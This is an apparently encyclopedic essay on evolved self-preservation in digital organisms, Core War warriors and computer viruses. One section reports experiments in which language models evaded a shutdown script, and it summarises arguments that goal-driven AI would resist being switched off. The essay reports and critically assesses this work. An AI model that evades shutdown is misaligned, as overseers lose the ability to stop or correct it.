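# Digital Organisms Evolved Under Survival Pressure and the Self-Preservation They Develop

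## How selection can make a program protect itself

A digital organism is a computer program that copies itself with occasional errors, so a population of them can evolve. Researchers have built worlds for these programs since the 1980s, usually inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one, and the programs cannot run outside it. Memory and processor time are limited, and programs disappear when another program overwrites them, the system clears them to make room, or an experimenter deletes them by rule. In some of these worlds, the programs that remained after many generations had ways of escaping deletion that no programmer had written. Related work has studied robots that must find energy and, more recently, agents based on language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) in simulated worlds where they can die.

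What such results show about self-preservation depends on what the word means and how the behaviour arose. A trait can spread through a population because it keeps copies of the program in existence, even if nothing in the program amounts to a wish to continue.

### Evolution inside a computer

The most often cited statement of what evolution requires is in the geneticist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970), which reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and success is heritable, so parents who contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring who do the same. While these principles hold, the population changes. Other writers divide the list differently, but *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) observed that the core is always some combination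 of variation, heredity and differences in fitness.

Lewontin pointed out that the list names no mechanism of inheritance, so genes are not essential, and that it does not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in an excess of broth undergo natural selection if one divides faster than the other. Molecules can also undergo selection, and Lewontin described experiments in which an enzyme copied strands of RNA in a test tube and occasionally made mistakes. Without a chemical inhibitor in the mixture, the original RNA and a resistant mutant both doubled every minute. With the inhibitor, the original doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, the ratio of mutant to original RNA rises about 1,400-fold in 41 minutes. The mutant withstands a threat to its own copying even though a strand of RNA cannot have aims.

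A computer easily meets the conditions for evolution. Copying a data structure in memory provides replication, and randomly altering some of its elements provides variation, as Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and robots. They consider the result real evolution, not merely a simulation of it. In *Digital Genesis*, Taylor, Dorin and Korb (2015) likewise hold that Darwin's logic applies to any system with variation, inheritance and differential reproduction.

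Selection can work even without random errors. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) covers evoloops, which are self-copying patterns on a grid whose cells all follow one fixed rule. The same starting pattern always leads to the same evolutionary history. Interactions between the loops still produced new variants, and some variants reproduced more than others without any part of the system scoring them.

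Selection can work in two ways, one of which Lehman and colleagues compare to horse breeding. In that kind, the experimenter writes a fitness function, a score that decides which candidates reproduce. To evolve a walking robot, for instance, the experimenter might measure how far each robot travels before it falls and breed from the controllers that went farthest. Most engineering uses of evolution work like this. The score is meant to capture what the experimenter wants, but in many of the anecdotes it did not.

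In the other mode, there is no score or target. Programs compete for processor cycles to run their copying code and for storage to hold the copies. Those that last long enough to reproduce become common. Tierra, where programs compete under a rule that kills some of them, is the best-known world of this type.

Under a fitness function, avoiding damage spreads only if it raises the score, as it might for a robot that must not fall. Under natural selection, a program has to stay in memory long enough to copy itself, so there is pressure to avoid deletion from the start. Experiments often combine the two. An experimenter can run an open competition and also cull organisms, deleting them by an imposed rule. In Avida, a later digital world, organisms passed a culling test by playing dead.

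*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that ordinary software also meets the three conditions. Programs differ, developers base new ones on existing code, and people keep using and improving the fast or convenient ones. But people do most of the copying and choosing, so ordinary software is more like the horse than the bacterium.

### A program that is hard to delete

A hypothetical example shows how programs can evolve to avoid deletion without anyone intending it. Suppose a memory holds 1,000 short programs and has plenty of spare room. In each round, every program writes one copy of itself, and then a cleaning routine deletes half of all the programs at random. The population stays level on average, since 2 × 0.5 = 1. To avoid corrupting data, the routine skips any slot that a program is writing to at that moment. Ordinary programs are idle when the routine runs, so this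 exception doesn't affect them.

Then a copying error duplicates one instruction, and the new program keeps rewriting one of its memory cells with the value already there. The rewriting is useless in itself, but the cleaner sometimes arrives during a write and skips the program, so the program survives a round 60 per cent of the time instead of 50. Its copies inherit the extra instruction and its advantage. The new line grows by an average factor of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 per round, while the other lines stay the same size on average. If chance does not wipe it out early, the new line will match the other 999 programs in number after about 38 rounds, because 1.2^38 is a little over 1,000. After another 38 rounds it will outnumber them a thousand to one, provided that crowding affects both kinds equally.

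Nobody wrote the programs that now fill memory to hold off the cleaner, though to an observer they would seem to be doing so. Nothing in a program represents the cleaner, deletion or the program's own future. The apparent defense is only a redundant write instruction. If someone changed the cleaner to delete busy slots before idle ones, the programs would keep rewriting their cells, even though this would now get them deleted sooner. A program that had a goal of surviving and could detect the change would stop.

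A variant that protects itself spreads only if it also makes enough copies. Suppose the extra writing uses up processor time, so that the variant makes only *c* copies per round on average. Its line then grows by a factor of 0.6 × (1 + *c*), which exceeds 1 only when *c* is more than two-thirds. A variant that copied itself half as often as its rivals would shrink by a tenth every round and die out, even though it was better at avoiding the cleaner.

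### Behaviour, goal and stake

People use "self-preservation" to mean at least three things, and most of the confusion in this area comes from mixing them up. Self-preserving behaviour lowers the chance of deletion or breakdown, whether or not anything in the system represents that aim. The redundant write instruction produces this kind of behaviour. A self-preservation goal is an internal aim of continuing to exist that guides choices across different situations, including ones that neither the system nor its ancestors have met. A system has a real stake in continuing if it matters to the system itself whether it continues. If a programmer made "stay switched on" the objective of a planning program, the program would have the goal, but it is far from obvious that being switched off would be bad for it.

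It is hard to infer a goal from behaviour, even in systems that can be questioned in English. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a small language model chose between "KEEP" and "STOP" in invented shutdown scenarios. The paper treats a preference for KEEP as a self-preservation-like response within the test, and states that this does not demonstrate an objective, motive or intention. The wider evidence is also limited. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues examined whether each study they reviewed measured the property in question and whether its findings would carry over to real use. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability. The models studied date from mid-2025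 or earlier, so the rating may not apply to newer ones.

### Self-protection by reasoning

A machine can also come to resist being switched off without selection. In a 2008 talk that appeared online as Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro asked AI researchers to consider a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so it ranks any action that lets someone switch it off very low and will act to prevent that. Nobody has to give it a fear of death. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argued that the same logic also applies to systems that did not evolve, though he allowed exceptions for odd goals such as turning oneself off.

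Philosophers call a reason to survive instrumental when survival is a means to something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) made the general argument that an agent with a goal that extends into the future can often do more for that goal by surviving, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival in itself.

How much this argument shows is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, breaks it into steps: surviving would help with a wide range of goals, so agents with those goals will probably try to survive, so they will probably avoid shutdown. The second step is doubtful because an agent may have several goals at once, including respect for what people want, and survival can help with one goal without serving the whole set. A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad discusses, is also conditional. Under six assumptions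 about an agent's preferences and planning, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if its shutdown button stays unpressed will reliably try to keep it from being pressed. If it prefers what it expects to happen after shutdown, it will try to press the button itself.

Some experiments have tested whether AI models resist shutdown, and the results do not suggest that the models aim to keep running. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Grok 4) evaded shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 per cent or less in the OpenAI models, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then strengthened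 the instructions for three leading models. Telling them exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance, and so did telling them that a more capable system would replace them and that they would be wiped out. That last result is hard to reconcile with a goal of survival. It fits better with models that were trying to finish the task and were unsure which instruction took priority.

Selection needs a population, many deaths and many generations, whereas the chess robot's reasoning needs one system with a goal and some ability to foresee consequences. Omohundro also argued that evolution can act only on weaknesses that competitors currently exploit, while a system that examines itself can consider every weakness it might have. The redundant write instruction, for example, works against one cleaner with one quirk, but a planner could prepare for a cleaner that nobody has built yet. However,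 a planner's reason to survive lasts only as long as its task, and may not extend to preserving any particular body. Bostrom noted that software able to duplicate itself may have little reason to preserve a single instance, as long as something with the same goals continues.

Selection may also give creatures that can plan both self-protective behaviour and survival as a goal. Bostrom would expect an evolved alien to have motives related to food, injury and predators, and humans seem to value their own survival for its own sake. Whether selection has done this in any digital population has to be judged case by case.

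### Machines that can perish

Neither route obviously gives a machine anything to lose, which some philosophers consider the real difference between machines and organisms. Hans Jonas, in his 1966 book *The Phenomenon of Life*, traced concern back to metabolism: an organism lasts only because it constantly replaces the matter it consists of. In his review *“The Phenomenon of Life”, by Hans Jonas*, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo explains that for Jonas, the purposes of a goal-seeking machine are derived and do not feed back into its constitution. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *The Enactive Approach*, developed this idea into a definition of precariousness for networks of processes that keep one another going. A process in such a network is precarious if it stops or runs down without the network's support, whatever outside help remains. In a living cell, the membrane holds the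 chemical reactions together and the reactions produce what repairs the membrane, so neither lasts without the other. More loosely, a precarious system stops existing unless its own activity keeps it going. Di Paolo and Thompson doubt that ordinary computation can fully capture this, because the conditions that a programmed decay rule runs on do not decay the way an organism's do. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, used a glider, a small moving pattern in the grid world called the Game of Life, to show that fragility depends on which aspects of a system are hardwired and which need upkeep. Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, disagree about the limits of computers and suggest that someone could design a precarious version of the Turing machine, the standard idealised model of a computer. If having a stake in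 continuing does require precariousness, a machine with concerns of its own would have to be able to perish, which is why some philosophers want to build a machine that can.

The cases differ so much that it helps to ask the same four questions about each. The first is what dies. It may be a stored program, a robot's supply of energy, or a simulated character whose underlying model remains intact. In the example above, a program's code would stay in memory indefinitely if the cleaner left it alone. The second is what determines which ones die or reproduce, which may be an experimenter's score, a culling rule, or the competition itself. The third is what passes from one generation to the next. If nothing does, the population cannot evolve, however many die. The fourth is what evolved, which may be a trick that fits one deletion rule or an aim that would still guide the system after someone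 changed the rule.

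## Core War: programs that fight to be the last one running

The oldest worlds of this kind were games, and people wrote all the programs in them. In August 1961 Victor Vyssotsky of Bell Labs in New Jersey proposed a contest called Darwin, in which several programs shared the memory of an IBM mainframe and tried to wipe one another out. Bell Labs' *Darwin, a Game of Survival of the Fittest among Programs* (1971) contains the original rules and a letter about the game by Vyssotsky, Douglas McIlroy and Robert Morris. Each player wrote one species of program. The program in control of the machine could call a referee program, the umpire, to find out what was at a given address. It could then delete an opponent there or claim free space for a copy of itself. Each species could protect up to 20 of its own cells, and a program that probed a protected cell lost control to the program it had probed.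 A player won by having the only species left.

McIlroy wrote a program only 15 cells long, so it could have protected every cell. The players lowered the limit on protected cells to keep it from being immortal. It still won a few rounds until the others found better ways of searching memory. According to *Darwin*, a short history of the game, the program could find and kill opponents but could not reproduce.

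Morris's program, 44 cells long, ended the contest within weeks. When it found the edge of an opponent, it probed a few cells further in. If that worked, it used the same distance on the next opponent. If it hit a protected cell, it changed the distance the next time it had control. Each new copy inherited a distance that had already worked, but the rest of the program stayed as Morris had written it.

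### The rules of Core War

In 1984 the computer scientist A. K. Dewdney published Core War, a descendant of this game that he built with a student, David Jones. Its memory, the core, is a ring of 8,000 addresses, so address 8,000 is the same as address 0. Each address holds one instruction in Redcode, a language made up for the game. Each instruction is a single elementary operation, such as copying a cell or jumping to another address. Two programs, which players call warriors, start at random places, and a simulator called MARS runs one instruction from each in turn. Neither warrior is given the other's location, and all addresses count forward or backward from the instruction that uses them.

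The core stores programs and data the same way, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's instructions or its own. One kind of cell, DAT, holds data that the simulator cannot execute. A process is in effect a marker for the next address to run, and it dies when it reaches a DAT. In Dewdney's first version, each warrior had one process. Later rules added an instruction, SPL, that splits one process into two. *CodeClash* (2025), which uses Core War to test language models' programming, gives the modern rule that a warrior is out when all its processes are dead, and the round is a draw if no warrior is out by the time limit.

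A process is what dies in Core War. Code, whether damaged or intact, has no effect until a process executes it.

### Copying and bombing

The shortest warrior, Imp, is one instruction long: MOV 0 1. The 0 means "this cell" and the 1 means "the next cell", so Imp copies itself one address forward. The simulator then moves to that address and runs the copy. Imp goes round the core this way, one address per turn, leaving a trail of identical instructions. It is hard to stop because it overwrites any DAT further along the ring before reaching it. An opponent has to hit the cell that Imp has just written, before Imp's next turn.

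Dwarf has four cells and stays where it is. If it sits at addresses 1 to 4, it looks like this:

1. DAT -1
2. ADD #5 -1
3. MOV #0 @-2
4. JMP -2

Execution starts at address 2. The ADD instruction adds 5 to the number in the cell before it, changing -1 to 4. The MOV instruction then adds that number to address 1 and writes a zero, which works as a DAT, at address 5. The JMP instruction sends the process back to address 2. On the next pass the stored number becomes 9 and the zero lands at address 10, and later passes write zeros at 15, 20 and so on. Because the ring has 8,000 cells, a multiple of 5, the zeros go all the way round without landing on Dwarf. They will hit any stationary program more than four cells long.

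When Imp meets Dwarf, the most likely result is a draw. Imp overwrites Dwarf's code with copies of its own instruction, MOV 0 1. Dwarf's JMP then sends its process back into those copies, and the process begins executing them. Both processes now run as Imps and follow each other around the circular memory. Dwarf's process has survived, but it no longer runs any of Dwarf's code.

A larger warrior can get around the bombardment by copying itself. Dewdney's *A program called MICE nibbles its way to victory* describes the winner of the first international tournament, held in Boston in 1986 with 31 entries. MICE, by Chip Wendell, is eight instructions long. A two-instruction loop copies it, one cell at a time, to a place about 833 addresses away. An SPL instruction then starts a process in the copy. The original starts again from the beginning, and every copy follows the same steps.

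Each side gets one instruction per turn however many processes it runs, so a thousand Imps each move a thousand times more slowly than one. Extra copies still help because the opponent has to find each one separately. MICE needs about 18 steps to make a copy, and one full sweep by Dwarf takes 4,800 turns (1,600 zeros at three turns each), enough time for MICE to write more than 260 copies. Some of those will also land on the enemy. In one of its tournament matches, a copy of MICE landed on the opposing program and destroyed it.

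Individual copies of MICE are expendable, though. Each one keeps checking whether its first cell still contains zero. If an Imp has overwritten the cell, the copy executes a DAT instruction and dies, so the Imp cannot take over its process. These shutdowns are part of how Wendell's design helps the whole side keep running.

Other programmers wrote warriors that detected attacks or repaired damage. One called Raidar kept a strip of 100 marked cells on either side of itself, and when one strip changed, it copied itself to the far side of the damage. Jones wrote another that held two copies of itself, compared them and replaced any instruction that differed.

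None of this is evolution, because people supplied all the new ideas, survival was the rule for winning, and the winner had no descendants after the match. The arms race was between programmers, who read each other's programs and wrote better ones. In November 2026, the *CoreWar "Koenigstuhl" Page*, a ladder on which every published program plays every other in its class, had 1,115 entries in one of its main categories. Programs credited to Stefan Kammann and "Forge-AI" were first, third and seventh, and *What is Core War?* describes Kammann's project as assisted by a large language model.

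### Code in a noisy core

In *Core-Evolution*, a group of physicists, Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues (1989), described a version of Core War with no players, no score and nothing to win. Their simulator, named VENUS in reply to MARS, had 3,584 addresses, the ten Redcode instructions of the time and room for 220 processes. Whenever a MOV instruction copied a cell, there was some chance that the cell would change into a random instruction. Running an instruction used up a local resource, which refilled a little at every update. The group called a core with a slow refill a desert and one with a fast refill a jungle. New processes occasionally appeared at random addresses to keep the system active.

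The hand-written programs, both the group's own and those other people had designed for Core War, all died out after a number of generations. This happened because a Redcode instruction depends on exact distances to other instructions, so almost any change breaks its program. Tierra, a slightly later system, used an instruction set designed to tolerate mutation better.

MICE was still useful as a seed. In jungles where instructions could reach distant addresses, runs that started with one copy of MICE went through a regular series of stages. The core first filled with copying loops. Errors then broke most of them, and some of the broken loops copied one instruction over and over, leaving long stretches of identical cells. In some runs, a new kind of structure grew out of these stretches and took over.

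The most durable of these structures was a mixture of MOV and SPL instructions. The MOVs copied both instructions into neighbouring cells, and the SPLs supplied the processes that kept both running. In one run, two such structures formed after about 100,000 updates, and the core then held more than 800 copies of each instruction, together over 44 per cent of its contents. Random changes hardly affected the structures, because they did not depend much on any one cell.

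Rasmussen and colleagues scored each structure by multiplying the number of interacting instructions, one less than the number of different kinds of instruction, and the share of possible disturbances that leave the structure working. A row of Imps scores zero because it has only one kind of instruction. MICE scores close to zero because any single change stops it from replicating. The MOV-SPL mixture scores well, but Rasmussen and colleagues called the measure crude and chose it after seeing what had evolved.

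Nobody designed the mixture, yet it persists in a noisy world where carefully engineered programs do not. But by Lewontin's principles it is a weak case of natural selection, because so little is inherited. The mixture spreads by expanding into whatever it touches, without making a true copy of itself, and roughly all that carries over from one moment to the next is the proportion of MOVs to SPLs. The group compared it to a network of chemical reactions whose products help to make one another.

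It was also only one of several outcomes. One jungle ended up with 2,859 CMP instructions, which compare two cells, and another had almost no activity, with 1,323 ADDs and 78 processes. Deserts produced nothing that lasted. Even the best runs stopped changing after three transitions, so the group did not claim open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new things. They attributed the halt to the fragility of the code and the small number of instructions.

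### Digital Red Queen

Other experimenters kept the contest but bred the programs that fought in it. In one attempt in the early 1990s, a warrior earned three points for a win and one for a draw, and the best of each generation became parents. Some of the offspring ended up during play as a single instruction that jumped to itself forever. Opponents that bombed at uneven intervals had trouble hitting the cell that held this instruction. These warriors hardly ever won, but they drew many matches and so earned points just by surviving.

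Most such work succeeded only in small cores, where random changes are more likely to produce a program that runs. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) replaced random changes with edits by a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, which received a Redcode manual and an instruction to improve a given warrior. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place. Biologists apply the name to species that must keep adapting because their rivals do.

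The procedure has two loops. The outer loop starts with one warrior and adds one per round. Each new warrior has to do well against all the earlier ones, which never change. The inner loop, within each round, sorts candidates into a grid by how many processes they start and how much memory they touch, and keeps only the best in each square. It picks one at random, has the model edit it, runs the battles, and stores the result if it beats the current holder of its square. The grid preserves unusual designs long enough for later edits to improve them, and the search did worse when the team removed it.

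The fitness function rewards a warrior for staying alive, and rewards it more when its opponents die. In a battle between N warriors that lasts T steps, each step is worth N/T points, which the warriors still running share equally. If two warriors both last to the end, they get 1 point each. If one dies halfway through, it gets 0.5 and the survivor gets 1.5.

Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round against each of 294 warriors written by people. Without evolution, a warrior the model wrote in one attempt beat 1.7 per cent of them on average. After 1,000 edits aimed at each opponent, the evolved warriors together beat or drew with 96.3 per cent. But the average evolved warrior beat or drew with only 27.9 per cent, presumably because it was specialised for the one opponent it trained against.

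The team then ran many rounds from 96 different starting warriors. They defined a warrior's generality as the share of 317 human-written warriors that it beats or draws with, and average generality rose with the number of rounds. One of the warriors they printed beats 80 per cent and draws with another 4 per cent. Training against a longer history also helped with a problem the Darwin players had met, in which species A overran B and then fell to C. Runs that trained against earlier champions had 77 per cent fewer loops in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A than runs that trained only against the latest champion.

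The most surprising result was that separate runs drifted toward the same behaviour, measured as a list of the warrior's scores against each human opponent. These lists grew more alike across the 96 runs, while the source code, compared by a text-embedding model, stayed as varied as before. The effect is weak and shows up only in statistics over many runs. On the fitted curve, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Some of the effect may also come from the warriors' generality, since two warriors that beat nearly every opponent will have similar scores even if they win in different ways.

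Averaged over all the runs, the best scores went to warriors that started many processes and touched little memory. An opponent has to stop every process to eliminate such a warrior. Among warriors with few processes, the better ones spread over more of the core. The averages are only a rough guide, because the same score means different things against different opponents, but they agree with what MICE showed in 1986.

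This arms race is narrower than the biological one because it has a single line of descent and old champions cannot adapt to new ones. Each round also changes the set of opponents less than the last, which partly explains why behaviour settles down within a run. The variation comes from a model exposed to a manual and a good deal of human-written code. Using larger models made no significant difference in early trials.

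### Whether being hard to kill is more than skill

Self-preservation is arguably a goal of these programs. A goal should still guide a system in unfamiliar situations, and the later Digital Red Queen warriors do cope with opponents they never trained against. Raidar goes further in one respect, because it detects nearby damage and moves.

But the new situations are all new opponents under the same rules. If someone changed the simulator so that SPL killed a process instead of splitting it, the best warriors would be among the first to die, since they split the most and nothing in them could detect the change. Raidar would keep copying itself away from altered strips even if moving had become fatal. Fixing this would take an author or another few rounds of selection. The same algorithm would also breed warriors that crash as fast as possible if the fitness function rewarded that. Only the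 language model, which edits the warriors but is not one of them, has any description of the game.

In this respect a warrior resembles a chess program that is good at keeping its king out of check. The skill is real, but survival counts only because someone decided it would. The score also doesn't track the warrior very closely, since Dwarf earned a draw even after it was converted into an Imp.

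It is also hard to find anything a warrior could lose. When a process stops, the warrior's file is unchanged and can be used in another match. Digital Red Queen keeps old champions as opponents, so one that loses every later battle still remains in the set, unchanged, until the run ends.

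## Computer viruses and the dispute over whether self-replicating code is alive

Unlike Core War programs, which cannot leave their simulator, computer viruses spread through machines that people use for other things, and the owners try to delete them. A virus is a piece of code that copies itself into other programs, called hosts, and runs when they run. In *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, the computer scientist Eugene Spafford (1994) gave the typical length as 200 to 4,000 bytes. The name dates from 1983, when Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, showed a class a small program that reproduced itself, and his adviser suggested calling it a virus. Ten years later there were several thousand viruses, mostly for MS-DOS, the operating system of the IBM PC.

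Living things generally act to stay alive and have something to lose, so calling a program alive can suggest that it does too. Whether a program is alive depends largely on the definition of "alive."

### One list, two verdicts

In a technical report, *Computer Viruses*, Spafford (1990) first asked whether computer viruses are alive. The report's test came from *Artificial Life* (Farmer and Belin, 1990). Farmer and Belin had listed eight properties they associated with living things and had already applied them to computer viruses. Spafford also included growth, which they had mentioned as a possible ninth property but thought too unspecific because rust and garbage dumps also grow.

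| Property | Farmer and Belin on viruses | Spafford on viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Is a pattern, not a particular object | Yes | Nearly, if computer storage counts as space |
| Reproduces itself | Yes | Yes, but the computer does the work |
| Stores a description of itself | Yes | Yes |
| Has a metabolism | Uses the host's | No |
| Interacts with its environment | Yes | Yes |
| Has parts that depend on one another | Yes | Yes, but reassembly restores it |
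| Is stable under disturbance | Only partly | Yes |
| Can evolve | Mainly through programmers | No |
| Grows | Not on the main list | Yes, infected systems roughly doubled each year |

Farmer and Belin largely agree with Spafford about what computer viruses do. They disagree mostly about how much of it to credit to the virus. Spafford compared a virus's reproduction to blueprints for a Xerox machine. Someone who follows the blueprints can build a machine that then copies them, but nobody would say that the blueprints had reproduced themselves. Spafford also argued against crediting the virus with a metabolism, since the computer would use the same energy if it ran a game instead. Farmer and Belin had already pointed out that biological viruses have no metabolism of their own either.

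Deleting part of a computer virus usually stops it from working, much as cutting an animal in two usually kills it. But if someone puts the missing part back a year later, the virus will run again. This matters for self-preservation because it shows that a virus, unlike a cell, doesn't need constant upkeep to continue existing.

The two papers seem to contradict each other on stability because they use the term differently. Spafford asked whether viruses cope with changes in their surroundings. Many do, since they run on most versions of a machine and adjust to full disks and other errors. Farmer and Belin also asked whether a virus still works after a change to its own code, and it almost never does. The hand-written Core War programs died out in a noisy core for the same reason.

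Spafford concluded that computer viruses are not alive, and that nobody could refine them into living things without drastically changing the definition of life. Farmer and Belin saw life as a matter of degree and considered computer viruses less alive than biological ones, though they expected that someone would eventually create one with a robust capacity to evolve. They saw a stronger case for life in the copying structures in VENUS, the noisy version of Core War, which they listed as a possible exception to their view that no program had yet produced life.

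### Hawking's parasites and Cohen's useful viruses

In August 1994 the physicist Stephen Hawking said at the Macworld Expo trade show in Boston that computer viruses should count as life (The Moscow Times, *Computer Virus*). In the lecture, published on his website as *Life in the Universe* (Hawking, 1996), he defined life as an ordered system that can sustain itself against the tendency to disorder and can reproduce. Such a system usually has instructions and a mechanism to carry them out, which in biology are genes and metabolism. Hawking called a computer virus a rather degenerate form of life because it has only the instructions and takes over its host's mechanism. He answered the objection that viruses are parasites by saying that most living things, including humans, are also parasites, since they feed on other living things.

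That answer deals with dependence, but the first half of the definition is harder to satisfy. A virus on a disk stays in order because the disk is stable, and the virus does nothing to repair itself. The whole population of copies comes closer to meeting the definition, because it can outlast any one disk. The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins agreed with Hawking that computer viruses are about as alive as ordinary viruses, but told Watts (1994), in *Hawking says computer virus is form of life*, "that's not very alive". Dawkins wanted a living thing to have some independence, which both kinds of virus lack.

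Cohen went further than Hawking and wrote a book about computer viruses called *It's Alive!* In a harsh review, the programmer Douglas Crockford complained that Cohen's definition of life also included fire and chain letters, and that by such standards a truck might qualify, since it moves, burns fuel and produces waste. Cohen's formal definition of a virus was also broad, and Spafford objected that it covered compilers and editors, which can produce copies of themselves too.

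Cohen also thought that viruses could be useful. USC Viterbi, the engineering school of Cohen's old university, describes maintenance viruses that would delete old files, free disk space and check for errors without an administrator. IT World Canada's *Viruses* describes a larger plan, in which programs would copy themselves onto idle computers and use the spare capacity for very large problems. The programs would outlast the hardware they ran on. The experimental worms that John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox described in 1982 were a precedent of sorts. They delivered mail and reclaimed file space, and like other worms, they travelled between machines without altering other programs.

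The antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev replied in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* that even viruses meant to do no harm waste people's time and money, because people have to remove viruses they don't want. Harold Thimbleby's "liveware" avoided part of this problem by announcing itself and asking the user's permission to run. A program that spreads by permission can avoid deletion without hiding if people want it, so selection would favour the versions people liked enough to keep.

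### How much of the copying a virus does

Spafford's blueprint and Hawking's parasite both raise the question of how much help a thing can have and still count as reproducing itself. In *Reproducer Classification Using the Theory of Affordances*, Webster and Malcolm (2007) tried to answer it by sorting reproducers according to whether they supply their own self-description and their own mechanism for turning that description into a copy.

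The mathematician John von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton, a theoretical machine with a tape of instructions and an arm that builds from them, supplies both a complete description of itself and the mechanism for copying it. The T4 virus, which infects bacteria, carries a complete description in its genes but relies on the bacterium for most of the mechanism. A compiler, which turns source code into working programs, can build a copy of itself only if someone gives it its own source code. A photocopied page supplies neither the description nor the mechanism, because the photocopier does the reading and printing.

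Webster and Malcolm then classified a simple computer virus and got two answers. If they treated the operating system as part of the laws of nature, the only outside helper was the computer's store of files, which the virus needed to find its own code. That put the virus with the compiler. If they treated the operating system as a separate helper, it also supplied part of the copying mechanism, which put the virus with the photocopy. They accepted that the same virus could be classified both ways, and suggested that the line between trivial and non-trivial reproduction could reasonably depend on the purpose of the classification.

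Spafford and Hawking probably could not settle their disagreement without first agreeing on where the organism stops and its world begins. Webster and Malcolm also conjectured that every reproducer at some stage joins with its helpers to form a complex that supplies both ingredients. A virus running on a computer would be such a complex, and so would a page in a photocopier.

The classification is relevant to detection. A program that relies heavily on the operating system makes many requests that monitoring software can watch. One that relies on it less is harder to detect while it runs, so efforts to detect programs create some selection pressure for them to become more independent.

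### Antivirus software as a selection pressure

By the early 1990s the most popular defence was the scanner, which searches a disk for patterns of bytes that match a list of known viruses. Much like the cleaning routine in the earlier example of the 1,000 programs, it deletes according to a rule, and whatever the rule misses keeps copying itself.

Spafford sorted viruses into five levels of sophistication, and the higher levels are easier to understand as responses to detection. The simplest viruses did nothing to conceal themselves, and a user might notice that a file had grown. Some infected the same file repeatedly, making it larger each time, so later virus writers had their programs mark infected files and skip them. But scanners could search for the mark, and people could add it to clean files to keep the virus out. Other viruses gave scanners false information or contained confusing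 code to slow analysis.

Polymorphic viruses, whose copies differ in form but do the same thing, make up the fifth level. Once a virus with a fixed pattern was on the list, scanners could remove every copy they found. Simple pattern matching could not detect polymorphic viruses because they had no fixed pattern. Watts reported in 1994 that polymorphic viruses written by someone known as the Black Baron had recently hit Britain.

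The levels are not strictly chronological, since Brain, the first significant MS-DOS virus, already had some means of concealment in 1986. Scanners alone did not determine which viruses spread. As many as several dozen new viruses appeared in some weeks, but few ever spread widely, so even a scanner with an outdated list gave most users adequate protection. Of the thousands of viruses reported, several hundred had established themselves. Spafford expected those to keep spreading for years even if nobody wrote another, partly because they survived on the many infected disks in archives.

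Changing form protects a virus from being recognised by its appearance, but not from an integrity checker, another defence of the time. This records a kind of fingerprint for each file and reports any file whose fingerprint has changed, whatever the virus looks like. Cohen and others proved that no program can detect all viruses without error. A scanner could catch every virus by flagging every program, but it would be useless.

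### Whether viruses evolve

By Lewontin's three principles, much of the change in computer viruses looks like natural selection. Viruses differ, some escape deletion more often than others, and their copies inherit the traits that helped. The principles don't require the differences to arise by chance. Farmer and Belin accordingly wrote that viruses do evolve, although mainly through human programmers, and that their code shows clear lines of descent.

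Spafford denied that computer viruses evolve on their own, and so did Thomas Ray, the biologist who created Tierra. Some viruses had more than a dozen known variants, but Spafford attributed these to programmers who had altered the code to get past antivirus software or to do different damage. Two strains of a Macintosh virus combined without a programmer's help, but the resulting viruses usually could not reproduce.

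Watts compared polymorphic viruses, whose copies vary without anyone rewriting them, to biological viruses that mutate as they pass between hosts. The comparison fails because a polymorphic virus's copies don't pass on their particular forms. If a scanner misses one copy because of its form, that copy's offspring take on new forms and lose the advantage. They inherit the ability to vary, which a person wrote. Spafford made the related point that the changes affect the code's structure but not its function.

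Selection does act on viruses, but people create nearly all the variation, and they design it to evade scanners. Farmer and Belin called this kind of change Lamarckian, after the biologist who believed that animals pass on what they acquire during their lives. A virus writer can see what went wrong with one version and correct it in the next, which is far quicker than waiting for a helpful copying error. The aim of avoiding deletion also belongs to the writer. The virus has self-preserving behaviour, sometimes an impressive amount, but one that changes its form would keep doing so even on a machine protected only by an integrity checker, where the disguise would not help.

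### Haseltine's claim that AI is alive

In September 2026, *A New Form Of Life* (Haseltine, 2026) revived the argument and applied it to AI, claiming that AI is alive by any working definition that draws on biology. The essay defines life by reproduction, variation, selection and the use of energy. William Haseltine, a former Harvard Medical School professor who has founded several biotechnology companies, had earlier written more cautiously that AI agents were becoming "something that resembles a living system".

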